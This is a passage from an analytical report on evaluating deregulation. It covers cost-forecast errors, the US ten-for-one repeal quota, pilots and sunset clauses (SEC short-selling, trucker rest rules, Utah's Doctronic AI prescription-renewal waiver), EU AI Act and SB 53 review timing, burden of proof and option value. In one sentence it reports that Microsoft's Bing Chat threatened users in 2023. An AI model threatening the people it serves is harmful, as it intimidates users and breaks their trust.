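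The third common cause is innovation. In 1986, when the EPA first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody could produce the substitute HFC-134a commercially. By 1991, most new car air conditioners in the United States contained it. Some adjustments needed hardly any technology. Officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers took various steps to avoid this and destroyed three.

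Forecasters can also expect too much innovation. The EPA assumed that companies would soon make large amounts of fuel from grasses and farm waste. They didn't, and in 2013 the price of the credits that fuel companies used to comply rose to as much as 1,400 percent above the EPA's estimate. That price is an upper limit on what the rule added to fuel prices. The EPA later cut the required volumes.

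### Do the errors reverse when a rule goes?

These studies have limits that matter more for loosening a rule than for tightening one. They cover few rules, and researchers chose those rules largely because data existed. About half of the studies in the review by Fraas and colleagues concern two programmes for power plants, which have to report unusually detailed figures. Nearly all of the studies concern rules that governments were introducing or tightening.

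If an agency reuses its old forecast to estimate the savings from a repeal, the error doesn't reverse. A cost forecast that was too high becomes a savings forecast that is too high. What reverses is the effect on the decision, because the mistake that once argued against the rule now argues for dropping it. Whether the estimate of lost protection is wrong as well depends on the cause:

| Why the old forecast was wrong | Savings from repeal | Added harm from repeal |
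|---|---|---|
| Firms would have taken the precaution anyway | Too high | Too high |
| Many firms did not comply | Too high | Too high |
| Firms found a cheaper way to comply | Too high | About right |
| The technology failed to arrive | Too low | Often too high |

The third row is the dangerous one, because only the savings are inflated and the repeal looks better than it is.

Money that firms have already spent on complying widens the gap between the forecast and actual savings from repealing a rule. Suppose an agency forecast that a rule would cost €100 million a year, €60 million for equipment and €40 million for running it. Firms found cheaper methods and spend €45 million on equipment and €25 million on running it. If the government repeals the rule, firms already own the equipment, so at first they save only the €25 million. If the agency reused its old forecast, it would report four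 times the actual savings until the equipment wore out. This problem doesn't arise if a government delays a rule before firms have bought anything, but then the forecast is also untested.

Other errors run in the opposite direction. Analysts usually assume a standard response to a change, and firms looking for savings may find more than the analysts did. Firms may also cut precautions the analysts expected them to keep, which would make both the savings and the harm larger than forecast. The rules that governments choose to loosen also probably include a disproportionate share that cost more than expected, like the one on biofuels.

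There are too few forecasts of what happens when a rule is loosened to say which effect is usually larger. The forecast for the repeal of Michigan's helmet law was about right, while the one for the end of the national speed limit was several times too high. But an agency considering repeal can look at what companies now spend, which it couldn't do when it wrote the rule, so it has little reason to use the old figure.

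### How often agencies check

According to Fraas and colleagues, every US administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to re-examine their existing rules. The Regulatory Flexibility Act also requires agencies to review, within ten years, any rule that significantly affects a substantial number of small businesses and other small entities. But these reviews have mostly not become routine, and they rarely measure a rule's actual costs and benefits, so an agency can complete one without learning whether the rule worked.

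Researchers find little material to study. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts for the 1999 version of their study and ended up with 25 rules. Several of the experts were sure that detailed evidence existed on particular rules, but the researchers could not find it.

### Cutting rules by quota

Since 2025 the US government has treated the review of existing rules mainly as a way to remove them. Soon after returning to office, President Trump issued Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to eliminate ten rules for each new one, up from two in his first term. The order also required the total cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year to be "significantly less than zero".

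The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews federal rules, published the results in *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*. It reported that agencies had completed 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to one, and had saved $211.8 billion. The White House (2025) put the savings at over $600 per American.

That figure is a present value, the worth today of all future savings. In *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, OIRA explains that it generally assumes savings last forever and discounts them by 7 percent a year. The total is equivalent to about $15 billion a year, or a little over $40 per person, if no later president restores the rules. The method treats delays sensibly. Postponing a $200 million annual cost by one year counts as saving $14 million a year, so an agency can't use a short delay to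 offset a permanent new rule.

In *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center argues that there is "far less to OIRA's reported results than meets the eye". OIRA counts deregulatory actions of any size but only significant new rules, which inflates the ratio between them. Of the 646 deregulatory actions, 428 were guidance documents, policy letters and similar material, and most of the other 218 removed obsolete text. The Treasury accounts for 61 percent of the reported savings, mainly from withdrawing tax guidance, some of it about provisions that Congress had repealed years before. Outsiders cannot check these estimates because the agencies' cost worksheets are not public.

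The second-largest saving, $47.7 billion, came from the Department of Homeland Security. Two of the department's actions formally rescinded security standards for chemical plants and the accompanying online portal. Congress had already let the legal authority for the standards expire in July 2023, so a study of whether chemical plants have become less safe should date the loosening from then. A before-and-after comparison around 2025 would miss the change.

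If the critics are right, the quota has so far saved less money than the government claims and has probably done less damage than its opponents fear, since withdrawing a rule that no longer has any effect harms nobody. But OIRA gives a repeal that endangers people the same credit as a harmless one that saves the same amount of money. An older order still requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of significant rules, but the quota doesn't count those benefits. An official who is short of deletions has a reason to pick rules that are quick to remove, whether or not they work.

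Supporters of the quota can reply that decades of asking agencies to review their rules produced very little. In *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, written for the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, Owens (2026) attributes the figures to disciplined review. OIRA says that it counts small actions to encourage agencies to remove unnecessary burdens of any size, and guidance documents can be burdensome. The quota has also coincided with a slowdown in rulemaking. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that agencies issued 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024, though part of that drop is normal because outgoing administrations hurry to finish their rules. A quota does force agencies to search their old rules, which is more than most review duties have achieved, but it gives them no reason to find out what effects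 those rules have.

The claimed savings have since grown. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) put net savings at about $1.1 trillion by July and reported that the government expected $1.5 trillion by the end of September. Much of the July total came from a single rulemaking, so one good review of that rulemaking would test a large part of the claimed savings.

After an industry petition, the Department of Labor proposed dropping a 2036 deadline for fitting fall protection to fixed ladders more than 24 feet high. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) calls the department's economic analysis "quite preliminary" and notes that it builds on the petitioners' figures. Industry's estimates have a poor record. Simpson cites a 1997 study of twelve environmental and workplace rules in which industry had overestimated the cost every time, and by more than double in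 eleven cases. The department could instead use the years before 2036 to compare falls from ladders that already have the equipment with falls from similar ladders that don't.

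## Pilots, sunset clauses and review clauses

A legislature that loosens a rule can write a test into the change. A pilot tries the change on some firms or places for a limited time. A sunset clause makes a rule or an exemption expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause orders an evaluation by a set date but does not itself change the law.

### What happens if nobody acts

Legislatures do nothing about most subjects in most years, so a clause matters mainly for what it does when they stay idle.

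| Clause | If legislators do nothing | The mistake that inaction can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset on the rule | Protection ends | Losing a useful rule |
| Sunset on the exemption | Protection returns | Restoring a useless rule |
| Review clause on the exemption | The exemption continues | Keeping a harmful exemption |

The chemical plant security standards had a sunset clause that applied to the rule itself. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and the standards lapsed in July 2023 even though almost nobody in Congress had voted to loosen them.

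A sunset on the exemption also has drawbacks. Firms can't plan around a rule that may come back, and they may behave differently from firms that are permanently exempt. If the lorry owners in the earlier example expect brake inspections to resume in three years, many will keep their testing equipment and mechanics, so both the savings and the extra deaths will be smaller than under a permanent repeal. Firms that hope to make an exemption permanent also have a reason to be unusually careful while officials are watching.

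### The parts of a usable clause

A clause for the region that stops inspecting lorry brakes might contain the following:

1. A date. Inspections resume on 1 January 2030 unless parliament votes otherwise.
2. A named evaluator. The national audit office, with its own budget for the job, reports by July 2029, so that parliament has six months to act.
3. A data duty. Police in every region go on checking the same number of lorries, and a haulage firm that stops reporting its crashes loses its exemption.
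4. A measure fixed in advance. The audit office compares lorry crash deaths in the region with those elsewhere, and the law states what increase counts as failure.
5. A trigger for early reversal. Inspections resume at once if a chosen warning sign passes a set level.

The date and the measure must be chosen together. With about 100 deaths a year in the region and 200 elsewhere, three years of data from before the change and three from after are enough to reliably detect a rise of about 28 percent, but not one of 10 percent. If a 10 percent rise would be unacceptable, the ministry needs a longer trial, a larger region or a more frequent event to count.

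The trigger needs similar arithmetic. Suppose that police normally find 200 lorries with dangerous brakes each quarter. A trigger at 240 would have about a 4 percent chance of going off by accident over three years. If dropping inspections raised the average to 250, the trigger would go off in the first quarter about three times out of four. A trigger at 210 would catch smaller increases but would soon go off by accident, and officials would learn to ignore it. If a minister must first decide that the level is serious, the public has no guarantee that the clause will take effect.

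### Short selling, 2005 to 2010

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, an American rule broadly allowed them to sell only when a share's price had last moved up, to stop them from pushing a falling price down further. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, decided to test whether such limits did any good.

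It took the shares in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large American companies, ranked them separately on each exchange by trading value, and exempted every third one. The selection wasn't quite random, but neither companies nor officials could choose who got the exemption, and the ranking spread large and small companies evenly between the groups. The exemption began in May 2005 and covered nearly 1,000 shares. Exchanges published data on their short sales, so outside economists could do their own analysis.

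Diether, Lee and Werner (2009) found that short selling increased in the exempted shares, while daily returns and volatility did not change. The cost of trading rose slightly for shares on the New York Stock Exchange. They concluded that the SEC could safely drop the limits permanently, as it had done for all shares in July 2007.

Share prices peaked three months later. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC banned short sales in about 800 financial companies for a few weeks. In February 2010 it voted 3 to 2 to bring back a narrower limit. Once a share has fallen 10 percent in a day, short sellers can, for the rest of that day and the next, sell it only above the highest price buyers are offering.

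The pilot's result was probably right for a calm market. But people feared short sellers mainly in a crash, and there was none between 2005 and 2007. When one came, the SEC had already lifted the limits on every share, so nobody could compare shares with and without them. The SEC could have kept the limits on a third of shares until after prices had fallen sharply. A pilot of a rule meant for emergencies should end after an emergency, or a realistic substitute for one, rather than on a fixed date.

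Researchers also used the pilot to study dozens of other outcomes, such as company investment. Heath, Ringgenberg, Samadi and Werner (2023) concluded that many of those findings were probably false positives, which are common when many outcomes are tested on the same data.

### Truck drivers' rest, 2014 to 2017

American truck drivers may not drive after 60 hours of work in seven days, or 70 in eight, but they can reset the count by taking 34 hours off in a row. In July 2013 the federal truck safety regulator tightened this "restart" by requiring the break to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m. and allowing drivers to use it only once a week. The regulator estimated that the package containing these limits would prevent about 1,400 crashes and 19 deaths a year. Trucking companies objected that the limits reduced working time and put more trucks on the road in the morning rush hour.

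In December 2014 Congress suspended the two limits and ordered the Department of Transportation to compare drivers who followed them with drivers who didn't. The department's inspector general would check the work. More than 200 drivers took part for about five months, using cabs fitted with cameras and logging devices and taking regular alertness tests. They worked their normal schedules, so the researchers could not assign the two kinds of break at random.

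Until then, this clause was better than most. But a year into the suspension, Congress decided that the limits would return only if drivers who followed them did statistically significantly better on all outcomes related to safety, fatigue, health and longevity, and work schedules. Suppose the limits really did improve four separate outcomes, and the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting each improvement. If those chances were independent, the study would detect all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). With ten outcomes, it would detect all ten only 11 percent of the time. A five-month study also can't measure longevity.

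The study was also far too small to measure an effect on deaths. Crashes involving trucks killed about 3,900 people a year at the time, so 19 deaths is a change of about half a percent. Detecting a change that small would take more than sixty years of national death data, even if nothing else changed. Counting near-crashes as well as crashes gave the researchers more events, but not nearly enough to find an effect of that size.

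In March 2017 the department reported that the study had not shown a net benefit from the limits, and the suspension became permanent. This result depended more on how Congress had worded the test than on the evidence. If Congress had instead let the suspension continue only if drivers without the limits did significantly better on every outcome, the same inconclusive data would have brought the limits back.

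Congress's first version of the test also had a drafting mistake. It did not make clear which rule would apply if the limits failed, and trucking companies feared losing the 34-hour restart altogether. Congress fixed the mistake in December 2016, three months before the results came out.

### Utah's waivers for AI

In 2024, Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive specific legal requirements for a company in return for safeguards and data. The Utah Department of Commerce says the aim of a second prescription pilot is to collect a year of evidence before changing state law permanently.

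The best documented waiver is for Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The chatbot may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if it is one of 192 listed drugs and a clinician has already prescribed it. The list leaves out controlled substances but includes blood thinners such as apixaban, where a wrong renewal could cause serious bleeding. Patients photograph their pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The chatbot then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

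Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The contract has several of the parts listed above. It lasts twelve months, and Doctronic must report every month on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The state can end the waiver at any time for any reason, and patients keep their right to sue. But the contract doesn't set the scores on these measures that would let Doctronic move to the next stage or make the state stop the pilot, so officials will have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

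Nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later stages.

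Results for the first five months followed in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. So in about 6.5 percent of all requests (0.72 × 0.09), the AI recommended renewal and the doctor disagreed. At that rate, about 65 of the 1,000 patients in stage two would get a prescription before a doctor objected. Most of these disagreements may be harmless, and two doctors would sometimes disagree with each other. The state could measure how often doctors disagree by sending a sample of requests to two doctors who can't see each other's answers or the AI's. The doctors in these figures work with Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review.

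The number of patients limits what the early stages can reveal about rare errors. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. If they still find none after 1,250 patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.24 percent, which would allow about 240 dangerous renewals a year if the AI handled 100,000. In stage three, doctors would see only 5 to 10 percent of the AI's renewals, so they would miss most of its errors unless a patient or pharmacist complained.

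In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before it started (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for stage one, but it doesn't settle who should judge whether to begin stage two. The five-member body overseeing the programme has no doctors on it, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In July, the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

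Officials can also change the conditions during the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, for example, considered whether to require the AI to see patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The freedom to adjust makes a pilot safer, but each change splits an already small sample, and only the patients seen after the last change show how the final version performs.

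Utah widened the experiment before Doctronic's first twelve months were over. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and reports that two large health systems have signed on. More pilots will produce more data, but they will also increase the number of patients and hospitals that would object if the waivers lapsed.

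### What sunsets do in practice

Supporters of sunset clauses expect them to make legislators look at the evidence before renewing a law. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) examined how the Israeli parliament had used temporary laws. These grew from 3.49 percent of all legislation in the first parliament to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. In a summary of the study, Bar-Siman-Tov reports that most of these laws did expire, contrary to the common belief that legislators renew almost everything. But the findings cast doubt on the idea that temporary laws go together with experiments and better regulation, and a law can expire without anyone having learned whether it worked.

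People also expect sunsets to help opponents agree. Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested this in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* by randomly assigning 1,639 American adults to read versions of a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public insurance. The versions had no sunset, an ordinary sunset, or a sunset that depended on an evaluation. Overall, sunsets did not increase support. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were not legislators, and none of the laws loosened a safety rule. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about accepting an exemption because it is temporary, since opponents may give up their opposition and get nothing in return if the exemption is later renewed.

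The largest claims for sunsets are economic. Jones and Quandt (2025) studied US states from 1963 to 2022, many of which adopted laws that end agencies or rules unless legislators renew them. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that income per person was about 27 percent higher ten years after a state adopted such a law. That is an extra 2.4 percent a year, which would more than double the usual rate of growth and is hard to believe of a review procedure. The estimate shrank considerably when Jones and Quandt left out states without a good match, and for some groups of states it was negative. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that campaigns for less regulation, and Jones for Vulcan Technologies, which sells AI software for reviewing regulations. Both organisations gain if states adopt more sunsets, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

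Quandt reports no measure of safety. A state could grow richer by letting useful protections lapse, and GDP would not show the injuries. Jones and Quandt also studied sunsets on agencies and rules, so even a sound result wouldn't show what happens when a government puts a sunset on an exemption.

Quandt observes that the early reviews eliminated agencies of little value, but the surviving agencies then learned how to pass, and the process became routine. Quandt advises states to require a vote for every renewal and to avoid automatic extensions.

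Routine renewal adds to the risk of a temporary exemption. If legislators renew two-year exemptions four times out of five, each exemption will last ten years on average (2 ÷ 0.2). An assessor who counts only the first two years of harm will miss four-fifths of the expected total. Expiry dates can also lower a law's projected cost. According to Underhill and Ayres, the 2017 US tax cuts were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, compared with $2.2 trillion without their expiry dates. Congress made most of the expiring income tax cuts permanent in 2025.

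Commercial spaceflight is the closest example involving safety. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing rules to protect people on board private spacecraft until December 2012, so that the industry could learn first. The law allowed the FAA to act sooner, but did not require it to, if a design or practice had killed or seriously injured someone, or nearly had. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one of its pilots. The FAA did not respond with passenger safety rules, and in 2015 Congress extended the ban by eight years. Further extensions have moved its end date to January 2028, turning an eight-year ban into a 23-year one.

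### Review dates in the AI laws

The EU's delay of the high-risk duties works somewhat like a sunset clause. The duties will begin in December 2027 and August 2028 unless legislators act again, so the default is protective. But outside the public sector, the exemption for systems already on sale has no end date. Legislators also did not require anyone to evaluate the delay, collect data on it or end it early if it does harm.

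The AI Act's general review clause is in the European Commission's *Article 112*, which the European Union left unchanged when it moved the start dates. The reviews will therefore come much earlier in the life of the duties than legislators intended in 2024:

| Report due | Subject | Months since duties for stand-alone high-risk systems began: 2024 timetable | Current timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
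| 2 August 2028 | Supervision, the AI Office, and the areas that count as high-risk | 24 | 8 |
| 2 August 2029 | The Act as a whole | 36 | 20 |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | 60 | 44 |

For AI inside products such as medical devices, the 2028 report is due on the day the duties start. If the stock of systems turns over in four years, as in the earlier model, the duties will cover only a sixth of stand-alone systems by then, instead of half.

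The content of the review is as much of a problem as its timing. In the 2028 report, the Commission must pay special attention to the authorities' resources, the fines they have imposed, the standards adopted and the number of companies entering the market. Nobody has to estimate how many people the duties protected. The Commission should consider effects on health, safety and rights when it proposes amendments, but it would have to find evidence of those effects outside the report.

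These reports will come too late to inform a second postponement. The first postponement took eight months to go from proposal to law, so at that pace a proposal to move the December 2027 date would have to appear by about April 2027. The only review due before then is a yearly check of which uses count as high-risk and which practices are banned. A useful review of the delay would report in early 2027 on whether the standards and national authorities are ready, because their absence was the reason for the delay.

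The change also gives the Commission a new power to switch off AI Act duties where sector laws give equal protection. The power lasts five years from July 2026, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the member states object. They can also revoke it at any time, and the Commission must report on it nine months before each term ends. Because the power continues unless somebody acts to end it, the five-year limit is not a true sunset clause.

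California's SB 53 has a shorter review cycle than the EU's four-yearly reports. From 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. Yearly advice suits a threshold based on computing power, which can become outdated quickly. But the department doesn't have to assess whether the law has reduced any risk, and its advice has no effect unless the legislature acts on it.

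The same law requires California's emergency services office to publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that developers report, also from January 2027. The summaries may be more useful than the review of definitions because they start a count of incidents while the duties are in force. If Congress overrides state laws in 2027, analysts will have perhaps a year or two of figures from before the change. That is too short a record to measure a change in rare disasters, and the summaries will leave out the details of individual companies. Analysts could learn from the override only if Congress kept the reporting duty after ending the others.

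## Deciding when the evidence cannot settle the question

An official can forecast the added risk, study similar changes and plan a review, and still not know whether loosening a rule is safe. This is usual when the possible harm is a rare disaster. The decision then depends on which side has the burden of proof, and on whether waiting would bring better evidence before anyone suffers permanent harm.

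### What an American agency must show

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to start fitting "passive restraints", which protect people who don't buckle up. They could choose airbags or automatic seat belts. NHTSA, the department's road safety agency, expected these to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA postponed the first deadline by a year and then dropped the requirement before it took effect.

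NHTSA still thought the technology worked, but carmakers' plans had changed. The agency had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags. Carmakers now intended to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly belts that owners could permanently detach. NHTSA decided that it couldn't count on belt use rising by even 5 percentage points, and that so small a gain didn't justify a rule costing about $1 billion.

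In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court sided with insurers who had sued over NHTSA's decision to drop a car safety rule. Carmakers had argued that judges should treat dropping a rule as leniently as a decision never to make one. The Court disagreed, writing that any presumption is "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record". All nine justices faulted NHTSA for not considering a requirement for airbags alone, even though the agency still called airbags effective.

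Five of the nine also found its reasoning about belts inadequate. Drivers have to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reconnected, works until somebody disconnects it again. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists already wore belts sometimes, and many of them might have left an automatic belt connected out of inertia. It mattered how many would, because a lower court had found that belt use needed to rise by 13 percentage points to justify the rule's cost.

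Under the ruling, an agency may drop a rule without proving that the repeal is safe, provided that it seriously doubts the rule's benefits and explains the evidence it has. It may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'", and it should normally explain why it isn't looking for more evidence before dropping the rule. In this case, a trial could have provided more evidence. In 1976 a transport secretary proposed trying passive restraints in up to 500,000 cars, mainly to get the public used to them, but his successor cancelled the trial as unnecessary. If some of those cars had had automatic belts, NHTSA could have counted how many owners left them attached.

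Justice Rehnquist, one of the four who disagreed about the belts, thought that a change of administration was a reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise its rules. McKarcher (2008), in *Restoring Reason*, notes that the majority did not adopt this view. The law later moved some way towards it when the Supreme Court, in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009), stopped lower courts from demanding stronger reasons whenever an agency changed its policy. In that case the broadcasting regulator had tightened its policy, deciding that a single swear word on television could count as indecent after years of letting isolated ones pass. The justices held, by five votes to four, that an agency need not show that its new policy is better than the old one. It must admit that it is changing course, stay within the law, have good reasons and believe that the new policy is better.

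An agency must still explain a policy change more fully in some cases, such as when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings. Suppose a regulator once found that brake inspections save 20 lives a year. If it now says that they save none, it has to explain what was wrong with the first figure. If it still accepts that figure but now thinks the inspections cost too much, it may need to explain less. Agencies therefore have some reason to defend a repeal as a change of priorities, which is harder for an outsider to check than a claim about deaths.

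An agency also needs to explain a policy change more fully when people have relied heavily on the old policy. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion does not count as serious reliance, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). By that logic, a company that has merely got used to lax enforcement has little reason to complain when the agency becomes strict again.

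Judges apply these tests to federal agencies. Congress, state legislatures and companies can drop a safeguard without passing them, and most changes to AI rules so far have come from legislatures or companies.

### Precaution and what it costs

A stricter position, usually called the precautionary principle, keeps a rule in place until whoever wants to loosen it shows that doing so is safe. This makes some sense because companies that want a rule gone usually hold most of the evidence about their own products and keep much of the savings, while other people bear the risk.

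But nobody can meet this burden of proof when the harm is rare. It takes about 300 years without an accident to show from experience alone that the chance of one is less than 1 percent a year. A government that insisted on such proof would never drop a rule against a rare disaster, even if the rule was useless.

Keeping a rule without proof has drawbacks too. An early version of this argument appeared in 1980 in the magazine Regulation, in an article now archived by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The article held that people live longer mainly because they have grown richer, so a society that gives up much of its income to pursue absolute safety will shorten its members' lives. This is plausible for very large losses of income, but a single rule costs far less. The European Commission's highest estimate of the saving from delaying the high-risk duties, €204 million a year,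 is about 45 cents per EU resident. An assessor who has already counted that money shouldn't also count the lives it might save, because money is valuable partly for the health it can buy.

A stronger version of the reply looks at what the particular rule prevents. The hypothetical audit rule for medical software, for example, delayed corrections, which caused two deaths a year. A government that demanded proof of safety before dropping the rule would keep causing those deaths while it waited.

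The burden of proof should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that keeping a useless rule wastes 100 units and dropping a vital one loses a net 200. Dropping the rule is then better on average if the chance that it is vital is below one in three, so supporters of repeal would have to show that the rule is probably useless, but not prove it. If dropping a vital rule would lose 10,000 instead, the chance would have to be below about 1 percent.

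### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Debate over AI rules has mostly been about what it takes to justify a new one. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, since a major law made without a clear understanding of them could do more harm than good.

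Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Evidence also tends to be missing for harms that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. On their own, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent. Industries have exploited missing evidence before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

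Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules limit how developers go about it, as nutrition labels do. The researchers accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, and they list 15 goals that would produce evidence, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They respond to the worry that this information would lead to heavier regulation by arguing that it could do so only by persuading people.

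They also pointed out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement had industry ties that it did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the statement's argument is wrong.

The gap has since narrowed. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a longer version in *Science*, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) announced. They warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to delay regulation, and they disclosed their own industry ties. They also urged governments to use policy to speed up evidence collection, for instance by encouraging tests before release, requiring disclosure, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting independent researchers. These proposals largely overlap with the 15 goals. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much evidence a government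 needs before it restricts what developers may do.

Neither side says much about removing a rule that already exists. The high standard for highly committal policy could be used to argue for or against repeal. Supporters of repeal can say that nobody ever proved the rule was needed, while opponents can say that repeal is itself a commitment if the harm would be permanent. The opponents' reading fits the reasoning better, because the concern in the 2024 statement was acting on poor understanding, and a legislature can do that as easily by repealing a law as by passing one.

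The argument about process rules applies more directly to loosening. If ignorance is a reason to introduce a reporting duty, it is also a reason to keep one, especially while the government is loosening other rules. NHTSA and the EU instead weakened their reporting requirements, NHTSA by cutting crash reports and the EU by shortening register entries.

Casper and colleagues say that process rules usually burden companies much less than substantive ones, but the cost of process rules varies widely. Many of the EU's duties for high-risk systems are about process, such as checking data, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. By the Commission's figures, the high-risk duties together cost hundreds of times as much as registering systems judged not to be high-risk. Nearly any duty that involves paperwork can be presented as a way to gather evidence, so its defenders should be able to name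 a decision that the evidence might change.

### The value of being able to wait

Evidence is most useful to someone who can still act on it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out what this means for irreversible decisions, using land development as their example. A government that leaves a valley alone now can still build on it next year, but it can't get the valley back after building. Waiting therefore keeps an option open, and an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out the value of that option.

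In an illustrative example, loosening a safety rule saves €10 million a year for ten years. There is a 90 percent chance that the rule was never needed, and a 10 percent chance that loosening it causes an immediate, permanent loss of €300 million. Money next year counts the same as money now.

| Decision | If the rule was not needed (90%) | If it was needed (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
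| Keep the rule for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loosen now; a permanent loss of 300 | 100 | 100 − 300 = −200 | 70 |
| Study for a year, then loosen only if it is safe | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Loosen now; a loss of 30 a year until the rule returns after one year | 100 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 88 |

Loosening the rule now is worth 70, the savings minus the expected harm, so an official who thinks only about today's choice will loosen it at once. Waiting a year and learning the truth is worth 81, which is 11 more. The official gives up 10 in savings during that year but avoids a net loss of 210 (the harm of 300 minus nine years of savings) in the one case in ten where the rule was needed, which is worth 21 on average.

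"Quasi-option value" means the 21 in Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper of that name, and the 11 in the OECD's guide for governments, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. Either figure corrects a calculation that ignored the chance to learn, and an assessor who compares all the options properly does not need to add it separately.

In the last row, the same potential harm is spread over ten years, at 30 a year. If nobody ever restored the rule, losses would reach 300 and loosening would again be worth 70. The other 18 comes from being able to restore the rule. Loosening now is better than waiting in this case, because the official learns the truth either way and also collects the first year's savings.

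The first three rows also show when forecasters' disagreements matter. If the chance that the rule was needed is below about 5 percent, loosening at once is best even though the loss would be permanent, which is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's argument. Between 5 and 33 percent, loosening now has a positive expected value, but studying first has a higher one. Above 33 percent, loosening now has a negative expected value, while waiting to find out is still worth 45 at 50 percent. So two forecasters who put the chance at 6 and 30 percent should both vote to wait.

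### Test first, or loosen and watch

The example supports testing before loosening a rule if loosening it could do permanent harm on a large scale, but loosening it and watching the results if officials would notice the harm and could easily stop it.

Few safety rules fall neatly on one side. A lorry crash is permanent for the people it kills, and restoring brake inspections won't bring them back. What matters is how much permanent harm builds up before the rule returns:

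harm before reversal = yearly harm × (years to notice it + years to restore the rule)

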